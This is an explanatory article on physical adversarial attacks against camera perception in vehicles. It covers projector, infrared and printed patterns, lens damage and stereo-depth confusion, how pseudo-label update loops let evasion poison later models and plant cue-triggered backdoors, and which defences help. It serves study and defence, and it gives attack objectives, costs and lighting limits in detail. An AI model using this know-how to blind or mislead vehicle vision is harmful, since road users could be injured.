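# Physical attacks on camera-based perception, and the slow corruption of systems that learn from what they see

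## How a camera system turns light into labels, and where it can be misled

Camera-based perception uses cameras and trained software to find and name things such as road signs, pedestrians or a face at a door. Cars, drones, robots and surveillance systems rely on it. A physical attack changes the image the camera captures without altering the software, which runs as designed but returns a wrong answer. The attacker may shine a lamp on an object, put up a printed pattern or scratch a lens.

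Research on these attacks grew out of work on digital images. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a trained model misclassify it, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. Physical attacks followed. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and Eykholt and colleagues misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. By 2023, a survey by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, covered 94 attacks.

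Most such attacks work only while the lamp is on or the sticker is in place. The problem is harder when a system learns from its own pictures, because a mistake made under the lamp can enter the model through training and remain after the lamp is gone. We therefore need to trace both how the system turns light into labels and how the labelled images are used to train the model.

### From light to label

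Take a speed-limit sign that reads 30, and a car that approaches it at night. In textbook form, the value that the sensor records at image point x in colour channel c is roughly

p_c(x) = g · [ ∫ E(λ, x) · R(λ, x) · T(λ, x) · S_c(λ) dλ + V_c(x) ]

E is the light of wavelength λ that falls on the sign, R is the share that the sign reflects towards the camera, T is the share that the lens lets through, and S_c is the sensitivity of the sensor behind its colour filter. V_c is the stray light that reaches the pixel, and g is the gain.

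An outsider can change nearly every term. A projector, a laser or a mirror changes E. Paint or a sticker changes R. A translucent sticker on the lens changes T, and a scratch that scatters light adds to V_c. The manufacturer fixes S_c, but it may differ from the sensitivity of the human eye, so an infrared lamp can affect a camera even when a passer-by sees nothing.

Attacks also differ in where they make the change. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts them into those that alter the scene, those that send light into the camera and those that alter the camera's front end. An altered sign affects every vehicle that drives past it, while an altered lens affects one vehicle wherever it goes. An investigator can therefore check the sign first if every car misreads it, or the lens first if one car misreads many signs.

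The image sensor sits behind the lens. *SoK* (2024), a review ("systematization of knowledge") of the security of camera pipelines in autonomous vehicles, distinguishes the sensor from the camera as a whole. Each pixel lies under a filter and measures only part of the colour. Many sensors read their rows one after another, so a lamp flickering too fast for the eye to see can produce stripes across the picture. Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe an attack that uses this effect, GhostStripe, in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*.

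An image signal processor turns these raw numbers into a picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps in order. The processor subtracts the sensor's black level, replaces dead or noisy pixels using their neighbours, fills in the missing colours at each pixel (demosaicing), scales the three channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral (white balance), corrects the colours and compresses the brightness range. An attacker in the street can't rewrite these steps, but some of them take their settings from the scene. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes a gain that follows scene brightness, and a correction for uneven brightness across the lens that shifts slightly with the estimated colour of the light. So a strong lamp beside the sign can alter the sign's pixels without lighting the sign. The processing can also hinder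 an attacker, because pixel repair and demosaicing fill in values from neighbouring pixels, which tends to remove very fine detail from a pattern.

The picture then goes to a detector, usually a deep neural network. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) write each detection as a triple (b, class, s), consisting of a box around the object, a label and a confidence score. For the sign, this might be a box around the plate, the label "limit 30" and a score of 0.97. Other sensors are of limited help here. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that a plate stands by the road, but Gupta and Passerone list traffic-sign recognition only as a use of the camera.

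A camera system seldom decides what a sign is from one frame. A pass, one complete approach of the camera to the sign, consists of many frames, and a tracker links the detections in them into one steady object. This smooths out stray errors, but it can also prolong them. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces how errors travel through vehicle software in 121 papers on sensor attacks. In its scheme, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames causes an intermittent error at best, which tracking can then make continuous. The 90 per cent figure is a convention for drawing the paper's diagrams, not a measured threshold. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an experimental example of a prolonged error, an attack called Tracker Hijacking that disturbs a few scattered frames and causes long-term tracking failure.

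Finally, planning software uses the tracked sign to set a speed. Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the one before it to be correct. But Zhang and colleagues insist that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee that the vehicle as a whole will cause harm, since the error has to persist through every later stage.

This chain describes modular systems, but some current systems are not modular. Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end driving, in which a single network goes from sensor input to driving commands. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier attacks with projectors, lasers, shadows and reflections mostly targeted convolutional networks, the older standard type of image model, rather than models that combine vision with language. Attackers can use the same physical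 methods against newer designs, but the published success rates may not apply to them.

### Misleading a finished model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when they occur in a model's life cycle. In evasion, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself, as with the lamp on the sign. In poisoning, the attacker changes the data a model learns from, so the trained model is itself faulty.

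The usual tool of evasion is an adversarial pattern, a pattern computed or chosen to make a vision model give a wrong output. For the computed kind, Guesmi and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where x is the clean image, f the model, δ the change and ‖δ‖_p a measure of its size, for example the number of altered pixels or the largest alteration of any one pixel. Under this condition any wrong answer will do. An attacker who wants the 30 to come out as 80 needs f(x + δ) = t, with t the label "limit 80", which is a stricter demand.

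One explanation for why a small δ can change the label starts from a linear model, whose score for a label is a weighted sum w·x over all pixels. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. If δ shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, the small changes add up over the many pixels in a picture. In a toy example that Guesmi and colleagues reproduce in their survey, shifting each input value by 0.5 raises the probability of one class from 12 to 82 per cent. Real networks are not linear, however, and the survey reports no consensus on why small changes mislead them.

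On a road, the attacker cannot set pixels directly. She can only change E or R in the first formula, and has to accept how the distance, angle, weather and camera affect the resulting image. The size of the change also matters less, since a driver may mistake a visible smudge on a sign for dirt. But the change has to keep working over many frames as the car passes.

How the attacker finds a misleading pattern depends on what she knows about the model. With white-box access, she knows its internals and can calculate which change will raise the score of the wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. With black-box access, she sees only the model's outputs, but she can try variations and keep those that help. Recent digital methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. With a real lamp and a real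 sign, each query means setting up a scene and taking a picture, so 1,000 of them take a lot of work, though someone who buys the same camera can do it in private. She can also train a substitute model, compute a pattern that fools it, and hope the pattern transfers to the target, as such patterns often do.

Exposure can't be judged by the mathematics alone, because attackers outside the laboratory often skip it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low and say the attacker needs no access beyond line of sight. They cite an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect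 sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier classified it as 80 km/h.

### The route back into the model

So far nothing in the car has changed, but a system may also store some of the images it captures. Gupta and Passerone's reference architecture includes a stage that stores and curates data, and they count operational images among the data an attacker might target. Once stored images are used in training, the system has an update loop, a route by which images taken in use change its later behaviour.

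Update loops come in several forms. A face recognition system may refresh its template, the stored features against which it compares a new image, each time it accepts someone. Some models use unlabelled incoming images to adjust their own parameters while in use, a method known as test-time adaptation. The form that matters most for the road sign is retraining on newly labelled images. Because human labelling is slow and expensive, a developer may let the current model label the new images and train the next model on these machine-made labels, called pseudo-labels. Version k of the model gives image x the label ŷ = f_k(x), the pair (x, ŷ) joins the training set, and version k + 1 learns from it. Developers often admit only images on which the model is confident. This keeps out doubtful cases but not confident mistakes, which are what a good adversarial pattern produces.

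An update loop joins the two types of attack. Gupta and Passerone describe poisoning as replacing a training set D with D′ = D ∪ Δ, where Δ holds the attacker's samples and a budget limits their number. Ordinarily, the attacker has to get Δ into the developer's files. With an update loop, she can shine a lamp on a sign so that the model mislabels the camera's image, and the pipeline then adds the image and its wrong label to the training data. Evading the current model therefore also poisons the next one. Her budget becomes the number of incoming images that show her sign under her lamp. The attacker's share is the fraction of the data entering the loop that she controls, and it may be tiny if she targets one sign and the data comes from a large fleet.

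Gupta and Passerone judge that poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline, or sustained physical proximity to the hardware. If the system has an update loop, being near the scene may be enough, but the attacker still has to return repeatedly. Vassilev and colleagues cite two related results. Detectors that guard industrial plants often retrain on operational data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant, and an attacker who feeds in imitation sensor signals during that time can teach the detector to overlook a later attack. This result involves an update loop but no camera. In semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, an attacker can compromise the model by poisoning a small fraction of the unlabelled images. This result assumes the attacker can place images directly in the training data, without having to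 get them captured by a camera.

A camera whose model never changes after installation has no such update loop. Anyone responsible for a system should therefore find out early whether its images are used for training or to update templates or parameters, and if so, who or what labels them.

### Three cases and one test

A one-off attack causes a wrong reading only while the interference is present, and leaves the system unchanged. Persistent interference is a lasting physical change, such as a scratched lens or a sticker, that keeps causing wrong readings but does not change the model. Slow corruption is repeated manipulation of what the camera sees that changes the model, its templates or its labels, so the error continues after the manipulation stops.

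To distinguish errors caused by physical interference from errors the system has learned, a tester can remove the interference, show the system the same clean scene and check whether the error remains. The tester has to remove every physical trace. Switching off a lamp is enough, but a scratched lens has to be replaced before the test is valid.

| Example | After the attacker leaves | With lens and sign restored as well | What has changed |
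|---|---|---|---|
| One sign, lit for a minute | The error ends | No error | Nothing |
| One scratched lens | The error returns whenever the light suits the scratch | The error ends | The lens |
| One sign, lit every night while the model retrains on its own labels | The error remains | The error remains | The model |

The third example is hypothetical. Suppose that the lamp makes the current model classify the 30 sign as 80. Cars pass each night and store the frames with the pseudo-label 80, and the developer retrains the model once a month. After some months, the model could label the sign 80 even at noon, with a clean lens and no lamp in sight. Whether this would happen depends on the attacker's share of the training data, on how many correctly labelled daytime images of the same sign counteract the wrong labels, and on whether a person ever checks the labels. Published work offers limited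 help with such questions because evaluations of attacks on vehicle perception tend to be short. Khan and colleagues identify this short-term bias and the scarcity of real-world tests as gaps in the field.

The test is easy to get wrong. The scratch in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* causes errors only when a suitable bright source lights it, so a tester who checks that car at midday may see no error and wrongly conclude that someone had used a lamp. The clean scene therefore has to include the original lighting, including any headlights and street lamps. An error can also last for some seconds because the tracker keeps a false object in memory. This is still a one-off attack, and a restart before the clean scene is shown clears the error.

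An error that remains shows that the fault lies in the model or its stored data, but not that anyone put it there. To show that, the tester needs evidence that an earlier version classified the same scene correctly. Even with that evidence, Gupta and Passerone note that natural changes in the data can produce effects much like those of an attack.

An error caused by a corrupted model can also be mistaken for a one-off attack. A model can learn to fail only when a particular cue is present. Vassilev and colleagues call this a backdoor, and researchers have planted backdoors triggered by ordinary objects such as sunglasses. If retraining had taught the model to answer 80 only under the lamp, the error would vanish when the lamp was removed, just as it would in a one-off attack. Running a saved earlier version of the model on the same lamp-lit images can expose this, because if only the newer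 version fails, the model has changed.

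## Patterns of light cast on an object

Projected light leaves nothing on a sign for an inspector to find later. But unlike a printed sticker, the projected pattern has to show up over the sign's own colour and the ambient light.

In an early demonstration, *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) aimed a projector at a printed photograph of a horse, filmed it with a webcam, and used a search program to move and recolour one bright square until the classifier's score for "horse" fell from 98 to 22 per cent. With a toy car, the score fell from 89 to 43 per cent, and "truck" became the top label. They then tested ten figurines and added two controls, plain white light and a randomly placed square. White light alone cut the mean score of a toy aeroplane from 1.00 to 0.15, the optimised square to 0.13, and the random square to 0.11. Four of the ten figurines kept a score of about 1.00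 under every kind of light.

Much of the damage therefore came from the lamp rather than the pattern. The classifier was small and built for low-resolution images, and its scores varied considerably with the object's position even without added light. Still, tests of cameras against projected patterns should include a run with plain light. A camera that fails under plain light has a general problem with lighting that a defence against computed patterns won't fix.

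In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues used a projector differently, adding virtual objects to the scene to deceive driver-assistance systems, as Biton, Shams and colleagues recount in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025). Disguising an existing object takes more calculation, and two 2021 papers presented methods for doing it.

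### Predicting what the camera will see

An adversarial pattern computed on a digital image usually stops working when someone projects it, because the projector, the paint and the ambient light all distort it. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, which introduced an attack called OPAD, put these distortions into a formula. With the symbols changed to fit those used earlier, the colour that the camera records at image point x is

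p(x) = A(x) · M(u(x)) + b(x)

Here u(x) is the colour that the computer sends to the projector, as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. M is the projector's nonlinear response, which turns those numbers into emitted light. A(x) is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the share of the projected red, green and blue that reaches each colour channel of the camera after reflecting off the paint at that point. b(x) is what the camera would record there from ambient light alone.

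Red paint reflects little blue or green light, so the entries of A for those colours are small, and a projector that shines blue light on the red part of a stop sign changes the picture very little. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) measured a real stop sign and found that the red area could take on only different shades of red, while the white area could turn bluish.

Because u(x) must stay between 0 and 1, the attack can reach only a limited set of colours at each point. It can work only if some combination of these colours makes the classifier give the wrong label. If A is close to singular, it maps many different projected colours to nearly the same recorded colour, so the set is narrow and the attack is hard. According to Gnanasambandam and colleagues, this happens with shiny objects and with pixels that are already saturated. An apple and a bright red shirt resisted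 the attack, while cloth and rough surfaces were easier to attack.

A projector can add light but can't remove it, so OPAD casts a uniform grey light over the whole object and then makes some points brighter and others darker. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say that most classifiers still work well under the uniform light alone. The aeroplane in *Projecting Trouble* is a counterexample, though with a much weaker classifier. In an outdoor demonstration, OPAD made a classifier label a metal stop sign "Speed 30". Gnanasambandam's team concluded that such an attack can't be made unnoticeable, because the pattern has to be strong enough both to survive the optics and to mislead the classifier.

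The attacker has to know A, M and b, or something equivalent. Lovisotto and colleagues avoided measuring each one. They shone 27 plain colours on the sign, recorded what the camera saw, and trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the projected colour and the paint. Its predictions were within about 1 per cent per channel. They made the recording with a different camera from the one they later attacked, so an attacker doesn't need the victim's camera for this step. She does need some time in front of the sign or a copy of it, though the recording took under two minutes.

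### One pattern for a whole approach

A pattern that works in a single picture may fail when the car has moved two metres. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which means choosing the pattern that does best on average over many simulated views. In slightly simplified notation, Lovisotto and colleagues look for the pattern u that minimises

𝔼_{z∼Z, ω∼Ω} [ J( f( z + ω(P(s, u)) ) ) ] + λ‖P(s, u) − s‖_p + TV(u)

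The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a clean picture of the sign, and P(s, u) is the picture that the projection model predicts when the projector shows u.
- ω is a random change of size, viewing angle, rotation and brightness, drawn from a set Ω of plausible changes.
- z is a road scene drawn from a collection Z, and the plus sign stands for placing the sign in it.
- f is the detector, and J adds up its scores for "stop sign" over all the boxes that it returns.
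- 𝔼 is the average over all these random draws.
- ‖P(s, u) − s‖_p measures how far the lit sign departs from the clean one, and λ sets how much that matters.
- TV(u), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring cells of the pattern. It penalises fine detail, which the camera would blur away.

Suppose pattern 1 lowers the stop-sign score to 0.1 at five metres but leaves it at 0.9 at ten metres, while pattern 2 lowers it to 0.3 at both distances. The averages are 0.5 and 0.3, so the method picks pattern 2, even though pattern 1 gives the lower score at five metres. Pattern 2 is also more dangerous for a system that tracks a sign over many frames.

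The average covers only the conditions the attacker simulated. Lovisotto and colleagues included viewing angles of up to 30 degrees and signs between 25 and 90 pixels across, and they did extra computation on the 20% of batches where the pattern performed worst. The whole calculation for the YOLOv3 detector took less than ten minutes on one graphics card and assumed white-box access.

### Why daylight weakens a projector

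Lux measures how much light falls on a surface. Suppose that the ambient light on the sign is L_a and that the projector adds L_p where the pattern is bright and nothing where it is dark. Two patches of the same paint then differ in brightness by the ratio

contrast = (L_a + L_p) / L_a = 1 + L_p / L_a

Lovisotto and colleagues got about 800 lux of white light onto the sign from two metres away. In a dim hall with 120 lux of ambient light, the contrast between a lit patch and an unlit one is 920 / 120, or about 7.7. On a sunny day, which they put at 18,000 lux, it is 18,800 / 18,000, or about 1.04. Changing the camera's exposure doesn't help, because it scales both patches together. If the exposure sets the lit patch to 255, the usual maximum, the unlit patch comes out at about 33 in the hall and 244 in the sun (ignoring the later compression of the brightness range). That gives the attacker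 a difference of 222 levels in the hall and 11 in the sun. To match the hall's contrast in full sun, the attacker would need about 120,000 lux from the projector, 150 times as much.

The measured results follow the same trend. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect, which here means the share of frames in which the system misses the stop sign. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are general object detectors, while GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN are small classifiers trained on German and American signs, respectively. The contrast column is calculated from the 800 lux given above, and the rest comes from Lovisotto and colleagues.

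| Ambient light | Contrast | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The figure of over 99 per cent that people often quote for SLAP belongs to the top row. It also depends on the model. At 300 lux the contrast is the same for all four, yet one misses the sign in every frame and another in about one frame in seven. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its eight-sided outline alone, which projected light doesn't change, but it took up to 14 times as long per image as YOLOv3. LISA-CNN also missed some frames with no attack at all, so part of its failure rate is its own. (Another table in the paper gives GTSRB-CNN somewhat higher rates, 56.5 and 12.8 per cent, in the two brighter settings.)

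For a road test, the team drove past the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, with headlights on and about 120 lux on the sign. They reused the patterns from the hall without taking new measurements. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame between about 18 and 7 metres, and the two detectors missed it in more than 77 per cent of them. Full-beam headlights would have weakened the pattern, but the team did not use them, reasoning that stop signs are mostly in towns.

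Distance also limits the attacker because the projected light spreads out. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a projector costing about $3,200 could reach the necessary 800 lux from 7.5 metres, and one costing over $44,000 could do so from 13 metres. They expect the attack to be practical on dark overcast days and near sunrise or sunset, when the ambient light on the sign is below 400 lux. Defenders can use a light meter to check when a particular sign is vulnerable.

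When the attacker has no access to the target model, the results depend heavily on which model the attacker uses as a substitute. At 120 lux, patterns computed for Mask R-CNN also hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7 per cent of frames and from Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested, though the team tested that service only within six metres. The same patterns never worked against GTSRB-CNN. At 600 lux, Google's service failed to detect the sign in 16.7 per cent of frames.

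### Infrared light and a printed film

A visible projection on a stop sign attracts attention. *Phantom of the ADAS* avoided this by showing images too briefly for people to notice, according to Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (NDSS security symposium, February 2026). Their attack uses near-infrared light, which a camera without an infrared filter records as a change of colour, mostly in the red channel.

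The attacker puts a transparent film printed with a pattern of small squares in front of an infrared lamp. In the camera's picture, the sign changes colour where the film lets the light through and looks normal where a square blocks it. The equipment costs less than $50 and takes tens of seconds to set up, whereas a projector that produced precise infrared images would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

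Zimmer and colleagues model the lit part of the sign as

p′_c = p_c + ρ_c(L_a) · p_red

where p_c is the value of colour channel c in ordinary light, p_red the value of the red channel, and ρ_c a factor that they measured at different levels of ambient light. It shrinks as the ambient light grows, for the same reason that a projector's contrast does.

With this formula, a black-box attacker can run her queries on a computer and needn't set up a lamp and a sign for each one. Her program takes the classifier's output scores and, for a chosen wrong label t, calculates the margin

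max_{i≠t} f_i(x′) − f_t(x′)

which is the highest score of any other label minus the score of t. If "limit 100" has 0.5 and the wanted "limit 30" has 0.3, the margin is 0.2. The program moves some squares at random, keeps the change if the margin falls, and has succeeded once the margin is negative. In dim light this took 28 queries on average to turn a speed limit into the highest limit, and 376 to turn a stop sign into a speed limit. For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues averaged the margin over simulated distances, angles, brightness levels, motion blur and small errors in aiming the lamp, as in expectation over transformation.

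The next table gives their results on simulated images, with one image per trial. The first four columns are for a classifier of German signs and the last is for the detector YOLOv8.

| Ambient light | Speed limit to lowest limit | Speed limit to highest limit | Stop to speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 95.1% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 100% |
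| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 95.9% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% | 67.9% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 84.5% |

Bright light hinders an attacker who wants the sign misread as one particular label much more than one who only wants it to go undetected. Making a stop sign register as a speed limit sign is the hardest task, probably because the two look so different. Success rates were mostly higher on American signs. In simulation, the attack also succeeded 97 per cent of the time against a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image model than convolutional networks.

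With a real lamp and a real sign, the results were as follows.

| Setting | To a lower limit | To a higher limit | Stop to speed limit | Any wrong label | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, camera still | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outdoors, camera still | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car at 10 km/h | 99.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Car at 30 km/h | 98.0% | 90.0% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 85.7% |

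The top two rows count patterns. The team made ten for each task, so 90 per cent means that nine worked. The bottom two rows count frames, and frames from one drive past a sign are not independent. In one video, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 162 of the 163 frames, but this counts as only one successful pass. It also shows how steady the error can be. A pipeline that accepts images for training because their labels agree from frame to frame would probably have accepted these.

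Stop signs did worse in the simulation than in the physical test, but the physical test used only one pair of signs for each task, while the simulation used many. The lighting also differed. The still tests took place at about 1,000 lux, and the lamp produced clearly visible patterns only up to about 1,100 lux. Reproducing the simulated successes at 3,000 lux physically would therefore need a stronger lamp, and full sun is far brighter than anything the team tried.

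Moving the camera sideways or further away had little effect on the success rate in most positions. But attempts to change the sign's reading to a higher limit succeeded only 50 per cent of the time at one steep angle, and 60 to 70 per cent of the time when the camera was seven to nine metres away and closer to the sign's side of the road. A second camera, of a kind sold for driver assistance, misread the sign with nine patterns out of ten. Dipped headlights had no significant effect, because European rules limit them to about 22 lux on a sign mounted two metres up and nine metres away.

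Zimmer and colleagues ran all of these experiments on their own cameras and openly available models. They did not test a manufacturer's system or how a vehicle reacts to a misread sign, though they informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi. They argue that an attacker can prepare a pattern on a substitute model without access to the target model. In simulation, patterns made for one sign classifier fooled a different one in 56 to 77 per cent of images, compared with more than 95 per cent for the model they were made for. Patterns transferred much better between the two detectors, with about 93 per cent still working.

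### Optimising the pattern in the scene itself

OPAD, SLAP and the infrared attack all depend on a model of the light, and every such model leaves something out. Biton and colleagues instead project a pattern onto the object, photograph it, use an existing attack program to update the pattern from the photograph, and project the new version. Because the photograph captures the effects of the real paint, lamp and lens, the attack doesn't need a model of them.

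They did this because printed patterns performed poorly. In their tests, two detectors recognised clean objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Patterns pasted into the digital image cut this to 0.66, but the same patterns printed as stickers cut it only to 0.90. Printing changed the colour of more than 99 per cent of the pixels. Even in a still laboratory scene, about 78 per cent of pixels differed between photographs taken 30 seconds apart, so a pattern tuned to exact pixel values is unlikely to work well.

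Learning in the scene worked better. With a single lens and YOLOv3, it reduced the confidence for a stop sign to 0, compared with 1.00 for a sticker, and the confidence for a model car to 0.16, compared with 0.96. The colour of the surface affected the results much as expected from the formula for A. The detector's confidence dropped by 100 per cent on white, light grey and yellow cups, and by 45 per cent on a blue cup.

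These are falls in confidence, though, not attack success rates. In the laboratory, the median fall grew from under 1 per cent at half a metre to 77 per cent at one and a half metres. This is weak evidence that the attack gets stronger with distance, because beyond one and a half metres the detector no longer found the model car even without a projection, so it was already close to failing at that distance. Biton and colleagues also call the method robust to ambient light, because they found no significant difference between 100, 200 and 400 lux. Those levels are all below the 600 lux at which SLAP had mostly stopped working, so the result does not show whether the method works in daylight.

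Outdoors, they tested one parked car and one stop sign with the detector YOLOv4. The car's score fell from 0.95 to 0, so the detector no longer found it. The stop sign's score fell from 0.95 to 0.39. Whether that counts as a miss depends on the threshold, and it would, narrowly, at the 0.4 that Lovisotto and colleagues used for YOLOv3.

The method needs a stationary object with a solid surface, in clear view of both the projector and the camera. The attacker also has to stay there, projecting one visible pattern after another, until the search is finished. For a defender, this is probably the easiest of these attacks to notice during preparation, but it is hard to reproduce afterwards because the pattern fits one scene.

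### Defences, and attackers who know about them

An infrared filter in front of the sensor blocks the infrared attack completely, even if the attacker knows about the filter. To get around it, she would have to switch to visible light, where people may see her. The argument for this defence is simpler than for any other discussed here.

Zimmer and colleagues say that the filter makes cameras worse at night and in other poor light, hampers the detection of lane markings, and adds up in cost across a large fleet. They therefore assumed a camera without a filter, and they name several manufacturers whose cameras, by their account, remain sensitive to infrared. A tester can easily check a given camera by filming a sign with an infrared lamp on and then off. If the frames look the same at every light level at which the camera will work, the tester can rule out this attack. The check has to include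 darkness, because some newer sensors are designed to show natural colours by day but stay sensitive to infrared at night. Zimmer and colleagues also tried putting an infrared-absorbing film on the signs themselves, but this was less successful because the film made the signs harder to recognise in ordinary light.

Other defences look for the pattern in the image. SentiNet searches for a small region that dominates the classifier's decision, pastes that region into other images, and raises an alarm if their labels change too. This suits stickers, but a projection covers the whole sign, so there is no small region to find. SLAP reports in its summary that its projections escaped detection in over 95 per cent of cases, though its detailed figures run from 93 to 100 per cent. The tests had to use a reimplementation of SentiNet with a different method for finding the dominant region. The patterns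 were not tuned to escape SentiNet, so an attacker who tuned them might do better still.

Zimmer and colleagues built a detector for their own attack. A segmentation model divides the picture into separate shapes, and the detector counts them, because a sign covered in projected squares has many more shapes than a normal one. On pictures from a still camera, about 2 per cent of attacks got through, and the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks that are caught, was 99 per cent. From a moving car, 25 per cent of attacks got through, the F1 score fell to 85 per cent, and accuracy on clean signs was 96.6 per cent. Since nearly every sign on a real road is clean, even an error rate of a few per cent would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

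The detector also needed different thresholds in the two settings, 22 shapes for the still camera and 9 for the moving one, and the team chose them partly from the same recordings. A distant sign shows fewer shapes, so a real system would have to adjust the threshold as the camera approaches. The team reports no test against an attacker who knows that the system counts shapes and therefore tries to use fewer squares. In the simulation at 2,000 lux, cutting the number of squares from 192 to 16 reduced success from 99.6 to 87.2 per cent for the change to the highest limit, and from 92.5 to 57.1 per cent for the change to the lowest. Nobody has shown that the sparser patterns would escape the detector, but defenders should test them because the change to the highest limit still succeeds so often.

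A third approach changes the classifier or its input. Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training set. Smoothing blurs the picture, and input randomisation randomly resizes and shifts it. The projector results below are counts of frames at 120 lux, and the infrared results are counts of simulated images at 10 lux.

| Attack and classifier | Defence | Success without defence | Success with defence |
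|---|---|---|---|
| SLAP, GTSRB-CNN | Adversarial training | 99.96% | 20.2% |
| SLAP, LISA-CNN | Adversarial training | 100% | 0.06% |
| SLAP, GTSRB-CNN | Input randomisation | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| Infrared, German signs | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 62.9% |
| Infrared, German signs | Local smoothing | 95.2% | 61.8% |
| Infrared, German signs | Wider smoothing | 95.2% | 67.7% |

Adversarial training looks best here, and it reduced accuracy on clean images by less than half a percentage point in both studies. At 600 lux, randomisation raised the failure rate of GTSRB-CNN from 13 to 51 per cent, because the classifier performed poorly on the resized images. This is unsurprising, since SLAP's patterns already allow for changes of size and position.

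But the attackers in this table didn't know about the defences. Lovisotto and colleagues say they tested only a defender who adapts to the attack. They showed the retrained classifiers the old videos, with patterns computed for the old classifiers. The instructions for repeating the infrared experiments also describe running the defences on attack images from an earlier experiment. The figures for adversarial training may therefore be low partly because the patterns were made for a different model, and an attacker who recomputed them could do better. The infrared figures are worse for the defender, because around 60 per cent of those attacks succeeded without being adapted to the defences. Biton and colleagues tested no defences and left them to future work.

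A fairer test includes the defence in the attacker's objective. In the formula for expectation over transformation, f becomes the retrained classifier, including any smoothing, and an extra term penalises patterns that trigger the detector. The tester then computes new patterns and projects them at the light levels where the camera will operate. A method that learns in the scene is simpler to adapt, because the camera can feed images to the defended system from the start.

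## Printed patterns, pulsed light and damaged lenses

Projected patterns fade in strong daylight and need someone to keep the lamp running. Printed patterns avoid both problems because they change how much light a surface reflects. They brighten along with the rest of the sign in stronger light, and the attacker can leave once they are up. The black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues stuck on road signs in 2018 relied on this. But the stickers stay there as evidence, and anyone who inspects the sign can find them and peel them off.

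More recent work also uses print to disrupt distance measurement and to give written instructions to models that can read.

### Stripes and the measurement of distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one appears at almost the same position in both. The difference in position is the disparity, and

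depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

where the baseline is the distance between the lenses, and the focal length and the disparity are both in pixels. Take an invented camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 m. The product is 84, so an object 12 m away has a disparity of 7 pixels. The table shows what happens if the software gets the disparity wrong by two pixels.

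| True distance | Correct disparity | Depth if 2 pixels too small | Depth if 2 pixels too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 21 pixels | 4.4 m | 3.7 m |
| 12 m | 7 pixels | 16.8 m | 9.3 m |
| 21 m | 4 pixels | 42 m | 14 m |

The same error barely changes the estimated depth at 4 m but doubles it at 21 m. For small errors, the estimate changes by about (depth)² / 84 metres per pixel. An error of a given size can also increase the estimate more than it can decrease it.

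To find the disparity, the software takes a small piece of the left picture, slides it along the same row of the right picture and picks the shift d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d). *DepthVanish* (2025) gives the reason why a repeating pattern interferes with this. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

and several shifts look equally good. Suppose that stripes on an object 12 m from the invented camera repeat every 4 pixels. Disparities of 3, 7 and 11 pixels then match about equally well, and they correspond to 28, 12 and 7.6 m.

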